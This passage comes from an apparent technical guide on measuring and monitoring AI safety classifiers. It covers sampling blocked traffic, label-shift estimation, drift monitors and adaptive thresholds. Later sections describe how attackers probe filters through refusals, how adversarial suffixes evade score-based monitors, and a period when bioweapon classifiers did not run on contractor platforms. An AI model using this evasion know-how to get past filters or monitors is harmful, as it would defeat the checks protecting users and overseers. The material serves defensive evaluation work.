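The lower rate prevents 60% of the harmful releases but makes the margin of error about two and a half times as wide. The sample contains only about 30 very high-scoring requests, each with a weight of 1,000, so a few extra harmful ones can move the estimate a lot. The team can reduce the margin to about 3.1 points by treating the two groups of scores as separate strata.

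Stripe had a more extreme version of this problem when it plotted precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. A payment with a score of 100 might have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, which gave it a weight of 10,000. The estimates changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Manapat suggests estimating the margin of error by bootstrapping: drawing perhaps 1,000 samples from the recorded payments, with repeats allowed within each, and measuring how much precision and recall vary between them. But if the recorded payments happen to include no high-scoring legitimate payment, none of these samples will either, and the estimated margin of error will be too small.

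### When release is unacceptable

A company can decide how much money it is willing to lose to the fraud it releases. Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of fraud a month for evaluation. An AI service could set a similar budget for mild harms. If a miss costs $99 and a wrong block costs $1, as in the earlier example, the nine harmful releases cost $891 a day and the 50 benign releases save $50. If a miss costs $100,000, the nine harmful releases cost $900,000 a day.

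Letting through a sample of traffic that would otherwise be blocked is reasonable for something like spam, but not for weapons or child abuse, where a single response could do serious harm. A service can exclude these categories from the sample, but its estimates will then cover only the remaining ones. It also has to rely on a classifier to recognize the excluded categories, so a disguised weapons request could end up in the sample as suspected spam.

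For dangerous categories, reviewing blocked prompts is the best substitute for letting some of them through. The team can also add the reviewers' labels to the training data, so that the filter isn't retrained only on traffic it passed, as long as the labels are weighted to correct for each prompt's chance of being selected for review. Reviewers may be too quick to agree with the filter if they know it blocked everything they read, so the team should mix in some prompts that passed.

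A service can also generate the response to a blocked prompt in isolation, without showing it to the user, to see whether the model would have refused or given real help. Doing this for all 5,900 daily blocks would add about 0.06% to the number of responses the service generates. The team should generate several responses to each prompt, because a model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. It also has to store the responses securely, since some will contain the information the filter was meant to withhold. Requests to AI agents are harder to test this way, because actually running the agent could damage other systems, and a simulated system may not behave like the real one.

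Isolated responses don't show what the user would have done next, but a fallback to a weaker model can give some indication. The user gets an answer and can continue the conversation, so a follow-up may show whether an ambiguous question was innocent, though people respond differently to a worse answer. A fallback is unsuitable for prompts that even a weak model could answer dangerously.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

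Lenders don't know whether the applicants they reject would have repaid a loan. Some estimate this with a method called reject inference. The lender trains a model on the applicants it accepted, uses the model to predict whether the rejected ones would have repaid, and adds those predictions to the data for its next model. The lender loses no money on bad loans this way, but the method assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded details. The lender can't test that assumption without lending to some of the people it would normally reject.

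In Manapat's example, 10,000 of the 900,000 payments below the threshold were fraudulent, or 1.1%. A company that assumed the same rate for the 100,000 payments above the threshold would expect about 1,100 frauds among them, but the sample of those payments that was let through implied 80,000. This method is crude, and a real lender would use more detailed records, but its estimate will still be wrong if the rejected applicants differ in ways that the records don't capture.

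*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which records of the observed cases are enough for a reliable estimate. First, among cases with the same recorded details, whether the outcome is observed must be unrelated to what the outcome is. This condition can fail when a judge reacts to something missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed, a condition called overlap.

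An automatic threshold satisfies the first condition because it uses only the recorded score. It violates the second because a request above the threshold has no chance of getting through. This is one reason standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision, a problem that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) raises. A let-through sample satisfies the second condition by giving every request above the threshold a known chance of release.

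De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as extra labels where the experts are consistent. An AI service could apply this to blocked prompts by labeling a prompt harmful when several reviewers independently judge it to be. But reviewers may share a mistaken belief, such as that only an attacker would use a certain technical term, and the classifier would then learn it.

#### Apple tasting

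Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called "apple tasting". The name comes from a 1992 example by Helmbold and colleagues, described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021). A worker in a packing plant looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it, which is the only way to find out if it is rotten. A worker who never tastes apples of a certain colour will never correct a mistaken belief about that colour.

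*Apple Tasting* (2023) measures a learner by its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in some set. A set of rules is learnable if regret per case shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows, even when an adversary chooses the cases. Nearly all earlier algorithms made some choices at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that randomness isn't necessary for any set of rules that is learnable in the easiest setting with full feedback.

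Such an algorithm would give attackers no random releases to wait for. But a team that chose its releases deterministically couldn't use inverse weighting, which requires a known random chance of release. The theory also counts all mistakes equally, which makes its guarantees less useful when one miss could be catastrophic. An AI service can often learn whether a blocked request was harmful by having someone read it, which takes the reviewer's time but lets no harmful request through.

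### Customers whose data the operator can't read

All these methods except counting flags require access to the data, which some customers don't allow. Under zero data retention, an arrangement common in regulated industries, the provider doesn't normally store prompts or responses. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements, so it could count how many of a customer's requests the classifiers had flagged, but it generally couldn't read those requests later.

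In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, since some attacks only become visible across many requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can get access when, for example, an automated system has flagged something. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Harmful requests that the classifiers miss are therefore harder to study than requests they block. A harmful request that no system flagged is less likely to reach a reviewer, and it will already have been deleted if evidence of harm appears two months later.

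Many regulated companies found even this difficult, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets companies store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitoring looks for signs of serious misuse across a rolling window of traffic and sends any alerts directly to the customer. The public beta began in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and that nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers.

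The monitoring may catch attacks that single-request checks would miss, but the provider learns less about its classifier. Suppose a quarter of flags come from customers whose data the provider can't read, and precision on the other flags is 15%. If none of the flagged requests it can't read are harmful, overall precision is about 11%. If all of them are, it is about 36%. Banks and hospitals probably send very different requests from the average user, so the team may be wrong to assume that precision is also 15% for these customers.

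The customer's own reviewers could narrow that range by labelling a random sample of blocked requests and reporting only the totals. The provider could then estimate the classifier's precision for that customer without seeing any text. It still couldn't use those requests to retrain the classifier, so if the classifier often flags a bank's fraud investigations as fraud, the provider would have to recreate the problem with synthetic examples.

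### Traffic the filter never scored

Error rates from a classifier's logs also leave out any traffic that never reached the classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap of this kind. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

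The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many lacked adequate screening. Anthropic said that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of these vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This is some evidence against widespread misuse, but the model flagged only about 1 in 110,000 exchanges, so it may have missed subtle requests.

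The classifiers' measured FPR and recall could have looked normal throughout, because unscored traffic doesn't enter either calculation. A simple way to find such a gap is to compare the number of requests the model answered with the number of scores the classifier recorded. The contractor traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a daily comparison should have exposed the gap if the count of answered requests came from a separate system that the internal setting didn't affect.

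Teams can also send known harmful test prompts through each route to the model and check that the system blocks and logs them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the main worry about the contractor gap is that similar mistakes probably exist elsewhere. He adds that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a jailbreak. Test prompts only check the routes a team already knows about, so to find others, the team has to start from the model's own record of what it answered.

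## Telling apart changes in base rate, benign use and attacks

Suppose the running example's flag rate rises from 0.059% to 0.10%, or from 5,900 to 10,000 requests a day. Attacks may have become about 5.6 times as common, or the FPR may have risen from 0.05% to 0.091%. An increase in attacks may justify more blocking, but a rise in the FPR means the filter is already blocking an extra 4,100 innocent requests a day.

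The flag rate is the same either way, but precision is not:

| | Normal day | More attacks | Higher FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 5,560 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 5,000 | 900 |
| Benign requests flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,100 |
| Precision | 15% | 50% | 9% |

Reviewers can usually tell whether attacks or the FPR has increased by labeling 50 randomly chosen flags, which takes about an hour. About 25 will be harmful if attacks have increased, but only four or five if the FPR has. Both may have increased. If precision is 30%, the filter is flagging 3,000 harmful and 7,000 benign requests, so the FPR has risen to 0.07% and the filter is catching more than three times as many attacks as before.

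### What flags can't reveal

False positives make up 85% of the running filter's flags, so the flag rate mostly follows the FPR. A 10% rise in the FPR increases the flag rate by about 8.5%, but a 10% rise in attacks increases it by only 1.5%.

This makes a loss of recall easy to overlook. If attackers adapt and recall falls from 90% to 50%, the filter catches 500 attacks a day instead of 900, but the flag rate only falls to 0.055%. A small fall in the FPR, from 0.05% to 0.046%, would have the same effect. Chance would move the daily number of flags by about 150, so a drop of 400 is probably not due to chance. But the difference between weekday and weekend traffic could easily be that large.

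Labelling flags helps here too, though the team needs more labels. Precision would be 9% if recall fell and 16% if the FPR fell, so a sample of 300 flags would contain about 27 harmful requests in the first case and about 49 in the second. A precision of 9% doesn't prove that recall fell, because the filter would also catch 500 attacks a day if recall were still 90% and the number of attacks had dropped to 556. It would then miss 56 attacks a day, compared with 500 if recall had fallen.

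By labelling flags, the team can count how many benign and how many harmful requests the filter flags. The benign count gives the FPR. The harmful count gives only the base rate multiplied by recall, and labelling more flags can't separate the two. In the worst case, attackers find and share a method that cuts recall to 50%, and harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 1,800 a day. The filter still catches 900, so the flag rate and precision don't change, but missed attacks rise from 100 to 900 a day.

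### Estimating a new base rate

To work out the base rate from the flag rate, a team has to assume that something else has stayed the same. One common assumption, label shift, is that the mix of harmful and benign requests changes but requests of each kind look the same as before. Recall and the FPR then stay constant. Another assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of texts changes but the chance that any particular text is harmful does not.

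*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia detector. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the detector flags about that share. In January it flags 5%. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, more people must have it.

Under label shift, a team can estimate the base rate by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the filter's own flag rate instead of a judge's:

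base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

A flag rate of 0.10% gives a base rate of 0.056%, or about 5,560 harmful requests a day.

Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, does the same for any number of categories. It uses labelled data to build a matrix of how often the classifier confuses each category with each of the others, then inverts the matrix to convert the classifier's predicted shares on new traffic into estimates of the true shares. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, but it requires that label shift holds, that the labelled data includes every category in the new traffic, and that the matrix is invertible. With two categories, the matrix is invertible as long as recall differs from the FPR.

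As with a judge, a small error in the FPR can make the estimated number of harmful requests badly wrong. The estimated increase from one day to another is much more reliable, because a constant error in the FPR cancels out when the team subtracts one estimate from the other. A rise in the flag rate from 0.059% to 0.10% means about 4,600 more harmful requests a day, if the FPR and recall haven't changed.

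#### Using the probabilities

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of just its flags:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct the probability of each new case for the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
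4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The correction in step 2 is easiest to write in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm at the new base rate / odds of harm at the old base rate)

If attacks become 5.6 times as common, a request that had a 1% chance of being harmful now has a 5.3% chance. An operator who uses the cost rule should therefore lower the threshold, but one who caps the FPR can keep it where it is, because benign traffic hasn't changed.

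Saerens and colleagues tested their iterative method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, the iterative method put its share at 14.7% and the flag-rate equation put it at 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with the iterative method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. On three medical datasets where the true share was 20%, the iterative estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%.

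These results are useful for common classes, but an error of 4.7 percentage points is 470 times the running example's base rate. The method also needs reasonably accurate probabilities, which many guard models don't provide.

Correcting for a change that hadn't happened slightly reduced accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues recommend testing for a change first. Their test compares how well the old and new base rates fit the new data. On the artificial data, it detected every change in ten repetitions and raised no false alarms. The smallest change tested was from 50% to 40% or 60%, far larger than any the running service would see.

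### When the estimate points the wrong way

Label shift requires attacks to look the same as before, but adaptive attackers change how their attacks look. Researchers have measured jailbreak detectors losing recall as attacks evolve. If recall falls to 50% and the flag rate to 0.055%, the flag-rate equation, still using the old recall, gives 556 harmful requests a day, and the team would conclude that attacks had fallen by nearly half. If it sets its threshold by the cost rule, it would then raise the threshold just when the filter was missing five times as many attacks as before.

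A change in benign traffic causes the opposite mistake. If the FPR rises to 0.091%, the equation still gives 5,560 harmful requests. The team would lower the threshold in response to a rise in attacks that hadn't happened, and block even more innocent people.

Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by reweighting the old labelled data to match the estimated new mix, then comparing it with the new traffic. If the assumption holds, the two should differ only by chance. This check could reveal a large change in benign use. But when only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, every attack could change completely with almost no effect on the comparison.

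*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* loosens the assumption by treating each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assuming that only their shares change. This could describe attackers who switch from a method that the filter usually catches to a known one that it usually misses, but not attackers who adopt a method absent from the training data.

### Monitoring all the scores

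A team can also look for changes in the scores of all requests, including the 99.9% that the filter passes. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For every possible score *x*, the team compares the share of recent requests that score *x* or lower with the same share in a reference sample. The statistic is the largest gap:

*D* = max |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|

If 80% of reference requests score 0.1 or lower, but only 65% of recent ones do, *D* is at least 0.15. Calculating *D* requires no labels. Lipton and colleagues prefer testing a classifier's outputs to testing its inputs, because single numbers are much easier to compare than images or text.

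But rare attacks barely affect the KS statistic. A rise from 1,000 to 5,560 attacks a day changes less than 0.05% of the running service's traffic, so it can't move *D* by more than about 0.0005. Even with a perfect reference, a standard KS test would need almost 9 million requests to detect a gap that small. Counting flags is much faster, because in 200,000 requests, about half an hour's traffic, the expected number of flags would rise from 118 to 200. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends running a test on a model's predicted labels alongside a drift monitor, and a team could do the same with flag counts and the KS statistic. The KS statistic works better for broad changes in benign use, such as those after a feature launch.

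### Leong's tests on four classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested KS monitoring on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long benign texts, real jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix (a string of tokens found by a search algorithm to lower the classifier's score).

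The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams of benign prompts. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and none on a matching benign stream. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 requests after the switch. The other 106 runs all involved false alarms, either before the switch or on the benign stream, and the monitor never missed a switch entirely.

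The delay before an alarm depended on both the classifier and the type of change. Paraphrases triggered an alarm after an average of 28 requests on DeBERTa's scores and 86 on ShieldGemma's. For adversarial suffixes, the averages were 37 for DeBERTa and 28 for ShieldGemma. A team that changes classifiers should therefore retest its monitor.

#### False alarms

The monitor raised false alarms on 2% to 9.5% of the benign streams, depending on the classifier. Each stream was 500 prompts long, and the running service receives 500 requests about every four seconds. At the same rates, a monitor that checked all of the service's traffic would raise roughly 400 to 1,900 false alarms a day.

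When Leong tested DeBERTa on benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on a representative sample of this mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Teams should therefore calibrate these alarms on their own traffic, as they should blocking thresholds.

#### Constructed changes and small samples

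The 86.8% figure comes from streams that switched abruptly from benign to mostly harmful prompts. It doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a few attacks scattered among millions of benign requests, or whether it can tell when a classifier has become less accurate. One of the five changes was also flawed because the test software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two thirds of the long texts. For those texts, the monitor was detecting the benign text around the missing passage.

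In a simulation with a constant mixture, the KS monitor needed about 20% of requests to come from the shifted group before it detected the change at least 80% of the time. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 requests to detect the change. Even 4% is 400 times the base rate in the running example. CUSUM also gave conflicting results on mixed benign traffic, with a false alarm rate near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

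A monitor that uses a classifier's scores can miss attacks that fool the classifier. Leong repeated the test with 22 suffix attacks that had fooled DeBERTa, and the monitor using DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the attacks scored about as low as benign prompts, so the distribution of scores hardly changed.

A second classifier can help detect attacks that the first one misses. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's exposed 37 of the 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored below its threshold. When Leong replaced the optimized suffixes with random ones, the same comparison raised only six alarms. But an attacker with access to both models can try to evade both. In a test with two versions of DeBERTa, this worked on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe. These samples are too small to give reliable detection rates for live attacks.

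#### Adjusting after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a system could adjust to a change without new labels. Conformal prediction can give each request a set of possible labels ("harmful", "benign" or both), calibrated so that the sets contain the correct label at a stated rate, here 90%. That rate no longer holds if the traffic changes, so reweighted conformal prediction gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic.

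To choose the weights, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old examples from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, it separated them so completely that nearly every old example received the same minimum weight, which is no better than not weighting them at all. The system gives no warning when this happens. After the switch to paraphrases, Llama Guard's sets contained the correct label 17.5% of the time, and reweighting added 1.5 percentage points. DeBERTa was the exception, improving from 39.5% to 78.5%.

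Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers before choosing the weights made the model less able to separate old examples from new ones. On the jailbreak collections, the compression raised coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure its effect on other changes. The old examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the labels as well as the wording, and reweighting isn't designed to handle both.

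### Separate alarms for misses and wrong blocks

The monitors described so far show that traffic has changed, but not whether the filter is missing more attacks or blocking more harmless requests. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to distinguish the two without labelling live traffic. They use labelled examples to train two probes on the classifier's internal activations. One probe estimates the chance that a decision to pass a request was wrong, and the other does the same for blocks. An increase in passes rated as likely errors suggests more missed attacks, and an increase in blocks rated the same way suggests more false positives.

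The monitor was tested on Llama Guard 3 with ten types of harmful content left out of the probes' training. In each test, the share of this new content rose gradually from zero towards 30% of traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. On the running service, that share would be more than a million attack requests a day. The tests didn't include attackers trying to fool the probes, and the method requires access to the classifier's internals.

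### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A team could instead let the system correct its threshold automatically after each error. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for doing this with predictions when the data keep changing. The system has a target error rate α and, after every outcome, updates the error level it uses to make the next prediction:

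next level = current level + γ × (α − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is the step size. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the level less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a 10% target and a γ of 0.005 to predict stock market volatility. Each error lowered the level by 0.0045, which made the next prediction more cautious, and each success raised it by 0.0005. The decreases and increases balance when one prediction in ten is wrong. For the shares of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, the method kept its error rate near 10% through the 2008 financial crisis, but a version with a fixed level did not.

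For a safety filter, α could be the cap on the FPR, and the level could be the share of a benign reference sample that scores above the threshold. Each false positive would then raise the threshold, and each benign request that passed would lower it slightly. After *T* outcomes, the average error rate would differ from α by at most

(max(starting level, 1 − starting level) + γ) / (*T* γ)

This guarantee holds however the traffic changes, but it covers only the average. With the running example's cap of 0.05% and a γ of 0.005, a single false positive would lower the level by ten times the cap. The level would fall below zero, and the filter would flag nothing for the next 1,800 benign requests. In the long run, the filter could spend about 60% of the time flagging nothing and still have the correct average FPR. A γ of 0.00005 would avoid these gaps, but the guarantee would then ensure that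 the average was within 0.01 percentage points of the cap only after about 200 million benign requests, or 20 days of traffic.

#### The need for prompt labels

The update rule needs to know after every prediction whether that prediction was right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods for adversarial data typically assume this feedback is available, and develops a method for cases where some labels are missing. To control the FPR, a team could review only the flagged requests and treat every passed request as benign, since only about 1 in 100,000 isn't. At one minute per flag, the review would take about 98 hours of work a day. To control recall, the team would need to find out promptly about each missed attack, which a team running an AI service usually can't do.

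Labels may also arrive late. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of τ steps effectively splits the process into τ separate sequences that take turns updating, each once every τ steps, so the system takes longer to correct itself. They suggest comparing the delay with how long past information remains useful. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well for one type of time series but less well for others. If reviewers take a day to label flags, their labels could still help a system adjust to a month-long change in benign use, but they would arrive too late for a six-hour jailbreak campaign.

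Automatic threshold adjustment can also hide a drop in recall. If a new feature makes benign requests score higher, the system raises the threshold to keep the FPR at its target. Recall then falls, but the FPR and the flag rate may look normal.

### Reading the signals together

The table shows how each kind of change would affect the running example if the threshold stayed the same. The grey zone normally contains 10,000 requests, 60 of them harmful. The last column assumes that innocent users who are blocked are as likely to appeal as before.

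| Change | Flag rate | Precision | Grey-zone volume | Appeals from innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059% | 15% | 10,000 | normal |
| More attacks of the same kind | 0.10% | 50% | up about 3% | no change |
| Benign requests score higher | 0.10% | 9% | probably well up | up about 80% |
| Benign requests score slightly lower | 0.055% | 16% | probably down | down about 8% |
| Fewer attacks | 0.055% | 9% | almost no change | no change |
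| Attackers adapt, and recall falls to 50% | 0.055% | 9% | up by 4% at most | no change |
| Attackers adapt, and attacks rise to 1,800 a day | 0.059% | 15% | up by 8% at most | no change |

A drop in attacks and a drop in recall look the same except in the grey zone, where the difference in volume is small. The team should therefore label grey-zone requests as well as count them. In a sample of 500, reviewers would find about two attacks if attacks had become less common. They would find about 22 if recall had fallen and the newly missed attacks scored just below the threshold, as can happen when attackers keep testing a filter. If those attacks scored close to zero instead, the grey zone would look normal, and the team would need evidence from outside the classifier, such as a second classifier or the histories of the accounts involved.

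## Attackers who learn from refusals and corrupt feedback

An attacker who gets a refusal learns that the request scored at or above the threshold, and one who gets an answer learns that it scored below. Attackers can't see or choose scores, so they can only change the text and see what happens. This takes many more attempts than if they could choose the exact score of each test request, when every reply would halve the threshold's possible range and ten replies would locate it to within about a thousandth of the scale.

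### How many attempts it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many yes-or-no answers a spammer needs from a filter to find a message that gets through and is still a good advertisement. The spammer has an ideal message, and every change to it makes it a worse advertisement. The spammer can find a version that gets through with little change without reconstructing the whole filter.

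Lowd and Meek's "Adversarial Learning" (2005) studies linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are numbers, a spammer can get a message through with changes as close as they like to the smallest that would work, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, even finding out whether one feature matters can be computationally intractable. But if every change is equally undesirable to the spammer, a manageable number of queries is enough to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, so a filter that is very hard to reconstruct can still give little protection.

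Lowd and Meek also trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran simulated spammers against them:

| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

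Starting with a short list of common words cut the number of queries by about 90% and required only a few more changes. The medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never got started (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). The filters stayed the same throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what the spammer learned would help against a filter that its owner often retrains.

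Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved more generally that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a close copy. But "close" means that the two agree on most ordinary traffic, which is a weak guarantee when flags are rare. In the running example, a copy that never flagged anything would agree with the filter on 99.94% of requests but be useless to an attacker.

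A classifier's decisions are much harder to hide from attackers than its scores. Spammers learned which messages had reached the inbox by including invisible images that loaded from their own servers when someone opened the message. According to 150sec, this feedback cut the number of words needed to get a message through from hundreds to fewer than thirty. An AI service gives similar feedback whenever it answers or refuses, and researchers have shown that automated probing can get past deployed AI classifiers.

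### The attacker's budget

Attackers stop changing a message when they would lose more from another change than they would gain by getting the message through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added to disguise it.

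The test used 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A second filter anticipated the spammer's changes by checking, for each message, which spam messages the spammer might have disguised to look like it. It missed only 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

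Both players in these tests knew each other's costs and methods, but real opponents don't. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game, it never settled. Once the filter learned to discount certain padding words, the spammer dropped them, the filter stopped discounting them, and they became useful again. A team that removes an old rule because nobody triggers it any more may likewise make the attack it blocked useful again.

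In later work, the defender moves first. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats the filter as a leader that commits to a rule and the spammer as a follower who responds to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the same structure for cases such as school admissions, where applicants want a high score. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so an applicant will change their features to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the effort counts for less than 2. The defender tries to classify people correctly by their original features.

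Hardt and colleagues find a simple solution when the cost of moving from *x* to *y* has the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*))

Here *c*₁ depends only on the starting point and *c*₂ only on the end point. The defender's best rule is then a threshold on *c*₂ that accounts for how far people can move.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which a school admits applicants by scores from 1 to 100, and everyone at 50 or above is qualified. Each extra point costs an applicant a third of what acceptance is worth, so applicants will raise their scores by two points but not three. If the school sets its threshold at 52, applicants at 50 and 51 raise their scores to reach it, those at 49 or below don't, and every decision is correct.

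Attackers want a safety filter to give their requests lower scores. If getting through is worth *B* units of effort to an attacker, and lowering the score by one unit takes *k* units of effort, it is worth lowering the score by up to *d* = *B*/*k*. The threshold must then fall by *d* to catch the same attacks. But most benign users don't know their scores and have no reason to change them in advance, so a lower threshold blocks more benign users.

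The table below uses Berlin's converted scale, on which the running example's threshold is about 0.56 and lowering the threshold by 0.20 multiplies the FPR by ten. The recall figures are invented for a case in which every attacker lowers their score by the same amount.

| Threshold | FPR | Wrong blocks a day | Recall, no change in scores | Recall, scores lowered by 0.10 | Recall, scores lowered by 0.20 |
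|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.46 | 0.16% | 16,000 | 96% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.36 | 0.50% | 50,000 | 98% | 96% | 90% |

If attackers can lower their scores by 0.10, the team can restore 90% recall by lowering the threshold to 0.46. Each day, this catches 200 more attacks and blocks almost 11,000 more benign requests, or about 54 for each extra attack caught. If attackers can lower their scores by 0.20, restoring 90% recall blocks 90 more benign requests for each extra attack caught.

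Nobody knows the true value of *d*, and it varies between attackers. A bored teenager may give up after three refusals, while a state-backed group can keep trying for months. A threshold low enough to stop the most determined attacker would block many innocent people.

The theory doesn't remove this problem. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the cost assumption behind the simple solution as strong and somewhat unrealistic. Without it, Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best classifier can be computationally intractable, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally optimal one is also hard. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a defender who doesn't know people's costs and learns from their responses over many rounds. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) study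 a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants, and find that a form of threshold rule is still enough to describe the equilibrium. These models give reasons to move the threshold, but a team has to use its own logs and red-teaming to estimate how far.

### What probing looks like in the logs

Someone testing a filter tends to leave a trail, because each attempt builds on the last. But innocent users can leave similar ones:

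| Pattern | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-duplicate requests | A script filling in a template | Whether the wording changes after each refusal |
| Blocks followed by a pass on almost the same request | Someone rewording a harmless question | How many attempts it took, and what the final answer contained |
| A pile-up of requests just below the threshold | A popular harmless prompt that happens to score there | Whether the pile-up moves when the threshold does |

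A single block followed by a pass is weak evidence of an attack. If 40% of the 5,000 people wrongly blocked each day reword their request and try again, 2,000 of them could produce this pattern, more than the total number of harmful requests. A run of 30 small changes with steadily falling scores is much more suspicious.

#### Testing for a pile-up

Attackers who stop as soon as they get through will often end up just below the threshold. Ordinary requests have no reason to gather there, so their numbers should change smoothly from one score to the next. On the running service, the neighbouring scores imply that about 610 requests a day should fall between 0.55 and 0.56. Suppose that 200 attackers each get one request into this band, bringing the total to 810. The team can compare the surplus with the variation expected from chance:

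*z* = (observed − expected) / √expected = (810 − 610) / √610 ≈ 8

A *z* above 3 is unlikely to be chance, so a surplus of about 75 requests a day would be enough to investigate. Watching for this surplus is far more sensitive than watching the total flag rate, because a change of 75 would be hard to notice among 5,900 daily flags.

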